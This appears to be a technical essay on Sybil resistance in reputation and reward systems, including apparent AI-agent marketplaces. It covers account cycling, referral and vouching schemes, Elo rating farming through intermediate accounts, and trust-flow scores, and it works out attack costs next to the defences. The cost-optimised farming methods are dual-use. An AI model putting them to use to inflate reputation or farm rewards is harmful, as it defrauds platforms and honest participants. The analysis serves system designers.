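Other systems let reputation grow only slowly, for example by one point a day. An operator can build up a thousand accounts at the same time, so this too mainly delays the farming. Friedman and Resnick found that a slow start, in which newcomers deal with each other for low stakes, is less efficient than having newcomers pay dues to veterans, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. This waste helps against farming, since an operator's main identity can't collect what the disposable ones lose.

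For a one-time reward, a platform can set a cutoff date that falls before the announcement. An operator then can't qualify by registering new accounts, but can still use old ones or buy them from others.

### Replacing identities without exceeding a limit

Some defenses limit how many fake identities can exist at one time. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a "re-registration attack", in which an attacker stays below such a limit but keeps replacing the identities. If a system tolerates 100 fake identities and the attacker replaces ten a day, the attacker will have used about 1,000 after 90 days. Banning the ones that misbehave achieves little, because the attacker was going to replace them anyway.

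The attacker never exceeds the limit at any moment, so a designer who checks only the current number of identities will see nothing wrong. If a voting system checks each identity only when it votes, the attacker can vote with one set of identities, delete them and vote again with another.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in defenses that rely on relationships with honest users. They assumed an attacker who pays to maintain each relationship, for instance by holding conversations. With $100 a week, an attacker who spends $5 a week on each relationship can keep 20 at a time. Replacing five of them each week would give the attacker relationships with 280 different people over a year. One system they studied, Persea, spreads data storage across its participants' machines. It did not take back the resources it had granted because of a relationship when that relationship ended, so the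 attacker's influence kept growing on a fixed budget.

Owners can get around a limit on agents by deleting and replacing them. A limit of five at a time allows 150 agents a month if the owner replaces them daily. To prevent this, the platform could count every agent an owner has registered in the past 90 days, including deleted ones. It could also require agents to be 90 days old, so each owner could supply a usable agent only once every 18 days on average.

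Under that age rule, an operator who wanted 11 aged agents a day would need 200 owners. Whether this matters depends on the price of an owner. Two hundred X accounts at ten cents each would cost $20 once, which adds very little per agent over time. Renting 200 personhood credentials at $2 every two weeks would add about $2.57 per aged agent, far more than the arena pays for one.

These figures assume that the operator's methods stay the same. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues argued that defenses aimed at individual fake identities are fundamentally limited because attackers adapt by creating identities that are hard to detect. Liu and colleagues suggested countermeasures to their own attacks but considered it an open problem to find a defense with proven guarantees against them.

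### Buying old accounts instead of waiting

An age requirement gives old accounts a resale value. The University of Cambridge team found small vendors who resell existing accounts or create new ones by hand and build them up for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a site that advertised "high trust" accounts for buying Google ads, at prices from £5 to €300. Another site sold TikTok accounts wholesale with automatic 24-hour delivery. Its stock included new accounts, accounts with 1,000 followers, and accounts whose owners had passed China's real-name check.

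An operator will age accounts or buy aged ones, whichever is cheaper. For example, if an aged arena agent costs 35 cents to produce but departing players sell theirs for ten, *c* is ten cents. The platform's waiting period then has little effect until those accounts run out.

A waiting period should count only the time the current owner has held the identity. ERC-8004 identities can be transferred, as the 6,975 Nookplot registrations were, and the blockchain records each transfer, so a marketplace could restart the waiting period when one occurs. But a seller can also give the buyer the private key that controls the identity, which leaves no record of a sale.

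Idena made buying an account risky by locking 20% of everything the account earned. Anyone with the key could withdraw the locked money, but doing so ended the account's verified status. An account that earned $10 a round would have $50 locked after 25 rounds. A buyer could not know whether the seller had kept a copy of the key, which would let the seller take the $50 at any time. The buyer also needed a person to take the next test. Ohlhaver and colleagues concluded that Idena had undermined account trading during the period they studied, but operators rented people's participation instead.

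Banning transfers also has drawbacks. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people who can sell their name when they leave have a reason to behave well until then. An honest business that changes hands might also want to keep its record. A marketplace can allow this by showing the full history but ignoring the new owner's ratings of other agents until a new waiting period has passed.

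### Paying fake identities to reveal themselves

Instead of making fake identities more expensive, a platform can try to buy information about them. In *Informant* (Margolin and Levine, 2007), a "detective" offers a reward for proof that two identities belong to the same party:

1. An informant pays the detective a deposit and names another identity as the target.
2. The detective gives the deposit to the target, together with the reward.

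If one operator controls both the informant and the target, the operator gets the deposit back and gains the reward. If the target belongs to someone else, that person can keep the money and the informant loses the deposit, so an honest participant has no reason to accuse anyone. Margolin and Levine proved that an informant's best strategy is to play only if they have multiple identities and would lose little by revealing them, and that the target will cooperate only if it is the same party as the informant.

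The detective doesn't know how much an operator would lose by confessing, so the protocol uses a *Dutch auction*, in which the price moves step by step until somebody accepts it. Because the detective is buying information, the offer starts low and rises. If one operator values a pair of identities at $3 and another values a pair at $20, the first will confess when the offer passes $3, and the detective doesn't have to pay more.

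The difficulty is that people can create identities in order to confess. The deposit moves between the operator's own identities and cancels out, so the reward is an outside reward. If the detective pays *r* for each pair and the platform then removes both identities, the profit from creating a pair is

r − 2c

In the arena, creating two agents costs ten cents. Once the offer passes ten cents, anyone can profit by creating a pair, confessing and repeating. The auction would keep stopping at about that price, because identities created just to confess have no other value to lose. The detective would keep paying for harmless fakes, and the offer would never rise high enough to draw a confession from the operator whose pair is worth $20.

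The detective can avoid this by keeping the reward below the cost of two new identities. If identities cost cents, the reward must be tiny, but with a $10 entry fee the detective could pay just under $20 a pair. Another option is to accept only identities that existed before the announcement. This works only once, because people who expect another round have a reason to create identities for it.

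Operators who already farm can also confess with identities they no longer need. An operator would confess with two used victims and leave out the main identity, so the detective might learn nothing about where the rewards went. The payment would refund part of the cost of the farm. With a $1 entry fee and a reward of 80 cents per pair, each disposable identity would cost 60 cents after the reward.

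The detective could pay only when one of the two identities has a high score or has collected substantial rewards. The operator would then lose something valuable by confessing, so the detective would have to offer a larger reward. The operator could still profit by building up a main identity, withdrawing its earnings and then selling the confession, unless the platform holds back the earnings long enough to cancel them.

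## Paying for vouches and referrals

Some platforms reward members for bringing in newcomers or vouching for them. A member who can create the newcomers can farm these rewards like kill rewards, except that each disposable identity only has to join.

### How an operator earns from vouching

If the example arena paid $1 for each new agent a member referred, an operator could refer disposable agents that cost five cents each and keep 95 cents per referral. The arena could withhold the bonus until the recruit had spent $10 on other agents' services, but the recruit could buy those services from the operator's main identity. The operator would then lose only the arena's fee on those purchases, so the fee would have to exceed 9.5% to make farming the bonus unprofitable.

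Other platforms might pay a recruiter 10% of what the recruit earns. If the platform deducts this from the recruit's income, an operator who owns both identities gains nothing. If the platform pays it on top, an operator can register a disposable identity first and have it "recruit" the main one. If the main identity then earns $1,000 from real customers, the operator collects an extra $100 from an account that cost five cents. A search for fake customers would not detect this, because the customers are real.

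A vouch can also earn money directly. Ethos, a reputation service for cryptocurrency users, has assigned 18% of its token supply to members who actively vouch for others, according to Blockworks. Members vouch by depositing ether behind another person's profile. Before the launch, Ethos' *The 4 Mechanics of Onchain Credibility* said this deposit was not at risk if the person they vouched for launched a scam token. If that is still the rule, an operator with two profiles could use one to vouch for the other and collect tokens without losing the deposit because of what the second profile did, unless Ethos has other checks that link the two profiles.

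### The red balloon payments of 2009

In 2009 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, offered $40,000 to the first team to locate ten red weather balloons placed around the United States. A team from MIT won in under nine hours. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) describes how the team had promised up to $4,000 per balloon: $2,000 to the finder, $1,000 to whoever recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. The offer attracted almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

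Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, the team's own account, point out that a finder could invent recruiters. The finder creates a fake identity, has it recruit another, and reports the balloon under the last name in the chain. With *m* fake identities, the finder receives

$4,000 × (1 − 1/2^(m+1))

The table shows the payments for a finder who also has one real recruiter:

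| Fake recruiters | Finder | Real recruiter | Left with MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $3,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $250 | $250 |
| 3 | $3,750 | $125 | $125 |

Recruiters can also use fake identities to increase their rewards. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2012) describes a participant who invites a fake identity and uses it to recruit everyone else. If one of those recruits found a balloon, the participant would get $1,500 instead of $1,000.

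The finder could wait to create fakes until they had seen a balloon, so they would never waste money on them. MIT could have prevented this by counting only recruits who had signed up before the balloons went up. Pickard and colleagues found no successful attack of this kind in their data, possibly because the contest was too short for people to notice the opportunity.

### Lower payments for longer chains

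*Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (2023) calls a reward rule Sybil-proof if nobody in the chain can gain by posing as several people. Suppose each recruiter must still get half of what their recruit gets, as in MIT's scheme. A finder who adds a fake recruiter then collects one and a half times the finder's payment for the longer chain. To cancel that gain, the finder's payment has to fall by at least a third with each link:

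| People in the chain | Finder | Recruiter | Recruiter's recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | – | – |
| 2 | $1,333 | $667 | – |
| 3 | $889 | $444 | $222 |

A finder who joined alone and invents a recruiter now gets $1,333 plus $667, the same $2,000 as before. But someone who heard about the contest from a friend would get $2,000 by signing up directly and $1,333 by naming the friend. MIT's scheme avoided this by paying the finder $2,000 however long the chain was. If anyone can sign up directly, no rule that pays recruiters can solve both problems. Preventing fake recruiters requires paying finders less if they name a recruiter, which gives them a reason to leave out a real one.

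*Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013) proposes giving most of the reward to the person with the answer and their direct recruiter. According to *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020), this scheme is Sybil-proof only on average, so a participant who learns more about the network may still profit from fake identities.

### How Babaioff and colleagues make cloning unprofitable

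Babaioff and colleagues studied a harder case, in which everyone a participant tells becomes a competitor. In Bitcoin, computers called nodes compete to authorize a transaction and collect its fee, so a node has a reason to keep a transaction to itself. Their model works as follows:

- The sender gives the transaction to several starting nodes, called *seeds*. Each node can pass it on to a fixed number of others.
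- A node can add clones of itself to the chain before passing the transaction on. It can't remove anyone who came before it, because the chain carries their cryptographic signatures.
- Every real node that knows of the transaction is equally likely to authorize it. Clones do not improve a node's chances.

The scheme sets a maximum chain length *H* and pays nobody if the chain is longer. Otherwise, each identity that passed the transaction on gets a bonus *β*, and the node that authorizes it at the end of a chain of length *h* gets

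fee + β(H − h + 1)

With a fee of $100, a bonus of $20 and a maximum chain length of five, a chain of three pays $160 to the authorizing node and $20 to each of the other two. The total is $200 for a chain of any permitted length. A node that adds a clone before claiming the fee gets $20 for the clone and $20 less for itself, so it gains nothing.

A node that adds a clone before passing the transaction on does get a second $20 if someone below it wins. But the clone takes up one of the five places, so the transaction reaches fewer nodes. The table shows what a seed earns on average when there are 23 seeds, each node can tell three others, and every other node passes the transaction on without cloning:

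| Seed's choice | Nodes reached below it | Seed's payment if one of them wins | Seed's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it on, no clones | 120 | $20 | $0.93 |
| Pass it on, one clone | 39 | $40 | $0.65 |
| Pass it on, two clones | 12 | $60 | $0.34 |
| Tell nobody | 0 | – | $0.08 |

The result depends on competition, because a node that knew it was the only one with the transaction could keep quiet and be certain of $200. The scheme therefore needs enough seeds that a node would still have rivals if it told nobody. Babaioff and colleagues then rule out bad choices one at a time. With enough seeds, telling nobody is worse than letting the transaction go one step further. Once every node does at least that, each faces more rivals, which makes the next-largest number of clones a bad choice too. This continues until every node passes the transaction on without clones.

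In this example the scheme costs twice the original fee and needs 23 seeds. A bonus as large as the fee would reduce the seeds to 15 but raise the total payment to six times the fee. Babaioff and colleagues also combine a small group of seeds that earn large bonuses with a second group that earns small ones. This hybrid needs only 15 seeds however long the chains are, and costs at most three times the fee on average. With exactly 15 seeds, it guarantees only that the transaction reaches about 53% of the network.

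A designer can't use the scheme for sign-up bonuses because the model assumes clones cannot win anything on their own. The rewarded event has to require something a new identity doesn't add, such as computing power.

### Why no scheme works against every strategy

A strategy is *dominant* if it is the best choice whatever everyone else does. Babaioff and colleagues proved that, if chains can have three or more identities, no reward scheme makes passing information on without cloning dominant for all nodes in the first three levels. The proof looks at the payment to the middle identity in a chain of three:

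1. Consider a node with one identity before it, whose own recruits tell nobody and add no clones. If the node passes the transaction on, its recruits compete with it and lower its chance of winning. It therefore needs some payment when one of them wins. It would then be the middle identity in a chain of three, so the middle payment must be above zero.
2. Now consider a seed whose recruits tell nobody but always make the chain exactly three long. They add a clone of their own if the seed has added none, and no clone if the seed has added one. By cloning itself once, the seed loses no recruits and collects the middle payment as well as the first. Cloning is never worthwhile only if the middle payment is zero or less.

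No payment can meet both conditions. The second step of the proof relies on recruits who behave strangely, so the proof doesn't rule out the scheme for participants who act in their own interest and expect others to do the same. But a designer should not assume that agents running plain scripts fit this description.

### Making vouchers liable for newcomers

Instead of paying for vouches, a platform can make them risky. Suppose a voucher locks a stake *S* and loses it if the platform catches the newcomer breaking the rules, which happens with probability *q*. Vouching for one's own disposable identity is unprofitable when

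qS > R − c

If a disposable identity would earn its operator $5 after costs, a $20 stake deters them only if the platform catches more than one in four of these identities. If it catches one in a hundred, the stake has to exceed $500.

The catch rate may be very low, because losing a match or leaving a good rating doesn't visibly break a rule. An operator can also wait until the voucher is no longer liable before misusing the account. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes that a member who vouches for a newcomer lock some reputation for a set period, and lose it if the newcomer is sanctioned for Sybil or collusive behavior in that time. During a separate probation period, newcomers can risk only small stakes and cannot vouch for others. If the voucher's liability ended before the probation did, nobody would be answerable for the newcomer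 when it gained full powers. Anyone who certifies on Ethos that a profile belongs to a human must lock a deposit for three years, Blockworks reports.

Holding vouchers liable also fails when the voucher is a disposable identity, because the operator loses only the cost of replacing it. If 100 reputation points cost $2 to farm, an operator who forfeits them loses $2. The loss per vouch is smaller if one stake covers many vouches. An operator who admits 20 identities behind a single $20 stake risks only $1 for each, so the platform should lock a separate stake for every newcomer.

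OMXUS, a small identity project, extends the penalty to the people who vouched for the voucher. This makes it harder to hide behind a disposable voucher, but it also punishes honest members for a decision someone else made. In the discussion thread for the ERC-8004 draft by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant suggested that established agents lend reputation tokens to new agents and lose some of those tokens if the new agents misbehave.

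High stakes may deter honest people from vouching before they deter operators of disposable identities. An honest person who misjudges one newcomer in 50 would lose an average of 40 cents per vouch on a $20 stake, often for no reward. An operator controls the newcomers they vouch for and can keep them from doing anything that would forfeit the stake.

### Vouch budgets and invitation trees

A platform can also limit how many newcomers each member may vouch for. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* includes a yearly limit, partly because members then give up more for each fake identity, since a vouch used on a fake can't be used on someone else.

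The effect of a limit on vouches depends on whether newcomers can vouch too, and how soon. Suppose each member can vouch for five others a year. If newcomers can vouch immediately, an operator with one accepted identity can admit any number in a day, since each new identity brings five more vouches. If newcomers must wait a year, the operator has six identities after the first round, 36 after the second and 216 after the third. If they can never vouch, the operator has only 16 after three rounds.

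Vouches can also expire. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that verified people vouch for websites using badges. Each person can obtain a fixed number of badges per period from an issuer, and every badge has to be renewed in the next period. Vouching for other people's sites uses up this quota, so the number of sites a person can support at once doesn't grow over time.

An *invitation tree* records who admitted whom, so a platform that catches one disposable identity can investigate or remove the whole branch. If one voucher admitted a hundred disposable identities and each has an independent 1% chance of exposure, the platform has a 63% chance of catching at least one, and can then trace the rest. The platform also has to look upward from the identity it caught, for example by suspending a voucher after two of its recruits are caught. Otherwise the operator could use identities that have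 admitted nobody for anything risky, and there would be nothing below them to remove.

Removing a whole branch can hurt many honest people. The largest recruitment tree in the balloon contest had 602 members. An operator could invite honest strangers through disposable identities so that the platform would hesitate to remove the branch. Freezing rewards during an investigation does less damage than expelling everyone. The platform can also withhold rewards for kills between members of the same branch, which would force an operator to get vouches from several unrelated people.

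### Vouching systems in use in 2026

In January 2026, arXiv, a server for research papers, began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an email address from a research institution had been enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that the change was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions.

The following month Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer, released Vouch, a tool that lets open-source projects accept code only from people on an approved list. He wrote in *Vouch*, as mitchellh, that AI tools had made it easy to produce plausible but very poor contributions. Vouch can automatically close a *pull request* (a proposed code change) if its author is not on the list. Maintainers can also *denounce* someone to block them. Each project sets its own policy. Hashimoto called the system experimental.

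Newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects can get a vouch by introducing themselves and describing how they would like to contribute, according to the FAQ quoted in Rudra (2026), *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. A language model can write such an introduction for almost nothing, so the vouch adds little to the cost of an identity. The limit on who may vouch matters more. Rudra reported that only people with write access to a project could vouch, so approved newcomers could not admit others. According to a slightly later copy of the documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*, members who sort incoming reports can also vouch by default, and a project can name additional managers. A vouch only allows someone to submit code, and a reviewer still decides whether to accept it.

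Projects can also import each other's lists, so an identity only has to satisfy the most lenient of them. In February 2026 a developer built a public index that scored each contributor by their vouches across GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, counted for more. In the discussion of rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, a commenter pointed out that someone could create many projects just to farm a score. Anyone can maintain their own project, so the rule that newcomers cannot vouch gives no protection once outsiders count vouches from every project. The developer planned to use the scores to approve contributors automatically, but said that few projects had adopted Vouch.

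No published figures show how many bad submissions Vouch has stopped or how many bad contributors it has let in. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) lists Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, among projects that restrict outside code. A contributor there needs only one vouch and can then submit changes without asking again, which makes an approved account worth keeping or stealing. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) notes that the malicious releases in two major attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that were already trusted.

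Robles and German also warn that people tend to form relationships with others like themselves, so maintainers may admit a narrower group of contributors. Future maintainers come from that group, and a project could gradually lose people who would have proved themselves through their work but knew no one in the project.

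## Discounting reputation earned from low-reputation sources

A platform can admit everyone and still give little weight to ratings and vouches from identities with no reputation, and to victories over them. Competitive games have long done this with Elo ratings, where beating a lower-rated opponent earns fewer points.

### What it costs to farm an Elo rating

The Elo formula uses two players' ratings to estimate how likely each was to win, then moves points from the loser to the winner. The less likely the result, the more points move. If the winner led by *d* points before the match, the winner gains

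K / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where *K* sets the size of the changes. US Chess, the American chess federation, used to set *K* at 32, 24 or 16 depending on the player's rating, according to Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*. It now calculates *K* mainly from how many games a player has completed. With *K* at 32, beating an equal earns 16 points, beating someone 400 points lower earns 2.9, and beating someone 800 points lower earns 0.3.

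Suppose a main identity starts at 1500 and beats new accounts that also start at 1500, using each account once. Treating the rating as if it rose smoothly, the number of wins needed to climb by *D* points is about

D/32 + 5.43 × (10^(D/400) − 1)

where 5.43 is 400 divided by 32 and by the natural logarithm of 10. A climb of 400 points takes about 61 wins and a climb of 800 takes about 562. Counting one win at a time changes these totals by no more than two. If accounts cost five cents, as in the example arena, the first 400 points cost about $3 and the next 400 about $25.

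Starting new accounts at zero would not change this, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings.

### How a second account cuts the price

A main identity at 2300 takes only 0.3 points from each new account it beats, and the account keeps the rest. The operator can extract more by placing an intermediate account between them:

1. The main identity and the intermediate account each climb to 1900 by beating 61 new accounts.
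2. The main identity beats the intermediate account about 61 times, which lifts it from 1900 to 2300 and moves 400 points.
3. Between those matches, the intermediate account climbs back to 1900 by beating new accounts at 2.9 points each. This uses another 138.

The operator needs about 260 new accounts instead of 562. The saving is larger if the intermediate account stays at a lower rating, although the main identity then has to beat it more often:

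| Intermediate account's rating | New accounts used | Matches between the main identity and the intermediate account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 562 | 0 |
| 1900 | 260 | 61 |
| 1700 | 114 | 185 |
| 1500 | 50 | 562 |

These figures assume that both players have the same *K*, that the intermediate account stays close to its target rating, and that the game allows unlimited rematches.

In the last row, each new account loses 16 points to an opponent with the same rating, so 50 accounts supply all 800 points. An auditor who knows only the Elo formula might estimate that those points cost $28, but an operator could get them for about $2.50. To find the lowest price, the auditor should divide the points the main identity needs by the most that one disposable identity can lose, which gives the number of identities the operator has to pay for.

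US Chess limits what players can gain from one-on-one matches. Both players need an established rating, which takes more than 25 games, and their ratings can differ by at most 400 points. The 400-point limit alone would not stop the operator in the example, because an intermediate account at 1900 is within 400 points of both the new accounts and a main identity climbing to 2300. Matches can also change a player's rating by no more than 100 points in 180 days and 200 points in three years, so an 800-point climb would take more than nine years. But these limits do not apply to tournaments.

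### Claude Bloodgood's prison rating

Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in Virginia, became one of the highest-rated chess players in the United States by playing other prisoners. According to Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood*, his rating rose from 1873 in 1978 to 2234 in 1994 and 2712 in 1996. US Chess ranked him second in the country that year (Borger, *Endgame*, 1999). In the five years from early 1994, he played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments. Virginia players who had faced him told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700 player.

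Critics accused Bloodgood of having prisoners lose deliberately to newcomers, which gave the newcomers high ratings, and then beating the newcomers himself. He denied it, saying he won because he was the strongest player in the prison and that he had warned the federation about inflated ratings in closed pools.

Both explanations could account for the same recorded results. A strong player who keeps beating beginners gains rating points honestly, and nothing corrects the rating unless the group regularly plays outsiders. Proof of personhood would not have helped, since Bloodgood's opponents were real people.

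In August 1996, the federation stopped using prison members' ratings for its "Top 50" lists and for invitations, as US Chess' *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* records. This removed the reward for a high rating but didn't correct the rating, and it excluded any prisoner who had earned a place honestly.

Newcomers' ratings are still a weak point. Suppose a player rated 1900 deliberately loses to an unrated adult at a tournament where each plays only that game. Under the current formula, the newcomer receives a rating of about 2285, and the 1900-rated player loses about three points. If the newcomer then loses to the same player at the next tournament, that player gains about 15 points, for a net gain of about 12. Beating the newcomer the first time would have earned less than one point.

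In *Possible abuse of TD privilege*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, players alleged that a tournament organizer had farmed points from newcomers in a similar way, but nobody proved it. One participant had considered keeping a player's rating within about 400 points of the average of their recent opponents, but worried about the rule's effect on an honest player rated 2350 who moves to a town where the best player is rated 1850. The rule would also permit the climb to 2300 through an intermediate account at 1900, as long as the operator's most recent matches were against that account.

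Someone in the same discussion joked about *bonus points*, which US Chess adds when a player does much better than expected. The federation does not take these points from other players, so they raise the total. Suppose four established players rated 1850 play each other twice, one wins all six games, and the other three split their remaining games evenly. Under the current formula, the winner gains about 125 points and the others lose about 21 each, so the group gains 62. If they took turns winning, all four ratings would rise.

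A designer also needs to test the software that applies such rules. When US Chess moved to a new rating platform in 2025, its ratings committee found several differences between the written system and what the old code did (Glickman, 2025, *Ratings Committee Report*).

### Weighting ratings by the rater's score

A marketplace can apply the same idea to ratings by giving more weight to raters with higher scores. In the earlier example, five real customers gave an agent an average of 40, and a hundred farmed ratings of 100 raised that to 97. If each customer has a score of 10 and each disposable identity has a score of 1, the weighted average is 80. If new identities have no weight, the average stays at 40.

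The operator can get around this discount by first having the disposable identities rate each other until they too have a score of 10. The weighted average is then 97 again.

The problem remains if the platform calculates all the scores together. Suppose every identity starts with an equal share of the total score and, in each round, passes its score to the identities it has rated. Disposable identities rate only each other, so any score that enters their ring stays there. If honest identities pass just 1% of their score to the ring each round, perhaps because a few customers liked the main identity's work, the ring has more than half of the total after 69 rounds and eventually gets nearly all of it.

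### Starting from trusted identities

*EigenTrust*, which researchers designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, limits this by sending part of the score back to a few trusted identities in every round. Each identity first divides its trust among the others so that the shares add up to one, which means it can't gain influence by giving out larger numbers. An identity's score in the next round is then

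(1 − a) × (score received from its raters) + a × (its starting share)

Only the trusted identities have a starting share. The fraction *a* controls how strongly the calculation favors them.

PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, works similarly. It models someone who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. In *personalized PageRank*, the jump instead leads back to a chosen starting point, so each user can have their own ranking.

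The table shows the ring's long-run share of the total score with 100 honest identities that pass it 1% of their score each round. Where the calculation sends score back, it sends 15%:

| Where the returned score goes | Ring of 100 identities | Ring of 9,900 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is returned | 100% | 100% |
| To all identities equally | 53% | 99% |
| To trusted honest identities only | 5.4% | 5.4% |

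With trusted starting points, the ring's share depends on which identities are trusted and no longer on the ring's size. If the operator controlled one of ten equally trusted identities, the ring's share would rise to about 15%.

Disposable identities can still help. If the main identity in this example has no ring and passes its score back to honest identities, it ends up with about 0.8% of the total. If it instead exchanges all its score with one disposable identity, its own share rises to 2.9%. A second disposable identity would not raise it further.

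*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes this attack, in which the operator connects two identities through very large reported transactions. The paper points out that limiting scores doesn't necessarily limit what an operator gets for them. Personalized PageRank scores can never add up to more than one, but an operator may still be able to obtain far more work from others than the operator's identities ever perform.

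### Why an operator can copy a score that treats everyone alike

A *symmetric* score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so relabeling the network does not change anyone's reputation (Traupman). Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof except one that ranks everyone equally, which is useless for choosing among them.

An operator can defeat any useful symmetric score by copying the network:

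1. Suppose the score ranks an honest agent, Bea, above the operator's main identity.
2. The operator creates a disposable identity for every identity in the network, including Bea and the main identity. The copies rate each other exactly as the originals did.
3. The network now has two identical halves, and the pattern of ratings does not reveal which half is real.
4. Swapping the two halves would leave the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric score must give Bea and her copy the same result.
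5. The operator controls Bea's copy and therefore has an identity that ranks as high as she does.

Copying a network of 1,000 identities at five cents each would cost $50, plus the cost of the ratings. The operator also needs to know who rated whom, which a public registry such as the one in ERC-8004 reveals. The argument depends on the operator being able to reproduce every rating cheaply, so it is weaker where each rating requires a real payment to someone outside the operator's control.

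Starting the calculation from a trusted identity breaks the symmetry. If it starts from a real customer who has rated Bea's customers, it can reach Bea but not her copy, because nobody in the real half has rated anyone in the copied half. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a chosen identity are Sybil-proof.

### A score based on maximum flow

In one such score, trust flows like water through pipes. Each person sets a limit on how much they trust each identity they have dealt with. A seller's score for a particular buyer is the *maximum flow*, the most trust that can pass from the buyer to the seller without exceeding any limit along the way.

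Suppose a buyer has dealt with Ana and Ben, who have both dealt with an operator's main identity:

| Who trusts whom | Limit |
|---|---|
| The buyer trusts Ana | 5 |
| The buyer trusts Ben | 3 |
| Ana trusts the main identity | 2 |
| Ben trusts the main identity | 1 |

Two units can reach the main identity through Ana and one through Ben, so its score is 3. The operator then adds 100 disposable identities. Each has a trust link to the main identity with a limit of 1,000, and the main identity has a link back to each with the same limit.

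The main identity's score is still 3, because all trust from the buyer has to reach the operator's group through Ana or Ben, whose combined limit is 3. Nothing the operator does inside the group can change that. No disposable identity can score more than 3 either, because it can receive trust from the buyer only through the main identity.

To raise the score, the operator has to earn more trust from someone the buyer trusts, directly or through others. If Ana raised her limit from 2 to 4, the score would become 5. If Ben instead raised his from 1 to 4, the score would also become 5 rather than 6, because the buyer trusts Ben with only 3.

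### When every disposable identity gets the same score

Each of the 100 disposable identities in this example also has a score of 3, since 3 units can flow to it through the main identity. If the buyer decides separately how much to risk on each seller, the operator's group could receive 303 units of trust instead of 3.

Cheng and Friedman's definition does not count this as a successful attack, because it requires at least one of the operator's identities to rise. Stannat and colleagues instead measure the ratio of the total score of all the operator's identities to what the operator earned through real work. They call an attack *strongly beneficial* if that ratio grows without limit as the operator adds identities, and maximum flow permits such attacks.

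Stannat and colleagues were revising an earlier result by Seuken and Parkes, who studied networks where members do work for each other and use scores to decide whom to help. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes argued that three reasonable conditions always leave a network open to unlimited gains:

- An identity gets a positive score if a chain of reported work connects it to the person calculating the score.
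- Adding an identity with no connections changes nobody else's score.
- For the person calculating, scores do not depend on names.

In Seuken and Parkes's attack, an operator's main identity first does some work for an honest member. A disposable identity then reports having worked for the main identity, gets a positive score and receives help from the honest member. Seuken and Parkes counted this help as gained without any work, which made the gain infinite. Stannat and colleagues objected that the main identity's real work should count too, which makes the gain limited. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

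However, Stannat and colleagues proved that the gain is unlimited if a fourth condition also holds, namely that adding another disposable identity does not reduce the scores of existing ones. If one disposable identity scores high enough to receive help, a thousand can each receive it for the same initial work. Maximum flow meets this condition, so the hundredth disposable identity gets a 3 just like the first. A chain, in which each new identity claims to have worked for the previous one, can have the same effect.

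They also give conditions that limit the operator's total score. Roughly, all the identities attached to one member must together score no more than one of them would alone, and the scores along a chain must shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. For example, a marketplace could let the identities that a member recommends share half of that member's score. If the main identity has a score of 3, the disposable identities attached to it share 1.5, those attached to them share 0.75, and so on. The operator's total can approach 6 but not exceed it.

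That is still twice what the operator earned honestly. In the paper, "resistant to strongly beneficial attacks" means only that the gain has a limit, so a designer also needs to calculate that limit and check whether reaching it would be profitable.

### Spending trust as identities use it

The buyer can also keep the operator's total at 3 by treating trust as credit that each transaction uses up. In a *credit network*, someone who wants a service needs a chain of available credit to the person providing it. If the main identity receives one unit of service from the buyer through Ana, its credit with Ana falls from 2 to 1 and Ana's credit with the buyer falls from 5 to 4. Credit in the opposite direction rises by 1 on each link.

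All the disposable identities share the same three units because each one reaches the buyer through the main identity and then Ana or Ben. Once the operator's group has used those units, it can't get more until a member does something useful in return.

Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, call this approach *Sybil tolerance*. It limits what an operator can gain without trying to work out which identities are fake. They describe three systems:

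- Ostra requires credit for each message, which limits spam.
- Bazaar allows a purchase only if the network has enough credit between the buyer and the seller to cover the price.
- SumUp allows a vote to count only if credit is available between the voter and whoever collects the votes.

*Sybil detection* instead labels each identity as real or fake. It assumes that honest members form one closely connected community, that an operator can create any number of fakes but persuade few honest members to connect with them, and that the system knows at least one honest member. Detection systems in effect rank identities by how well connected they are to that member and treat those below a cutoff as fake.

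Viswanath and colleagues point out that real social networks often don't have this shape. Many people belong to small groups with few connections to the rest of the network, and even some well-connected networks consist of several separate communities. A detection system can't distinguish such a group from a ring of disposable identities. If it accepts only the trusted member's own community, it rejects honest people in the others. If it accepts more communities, it may admit the operator's ring as one of them.

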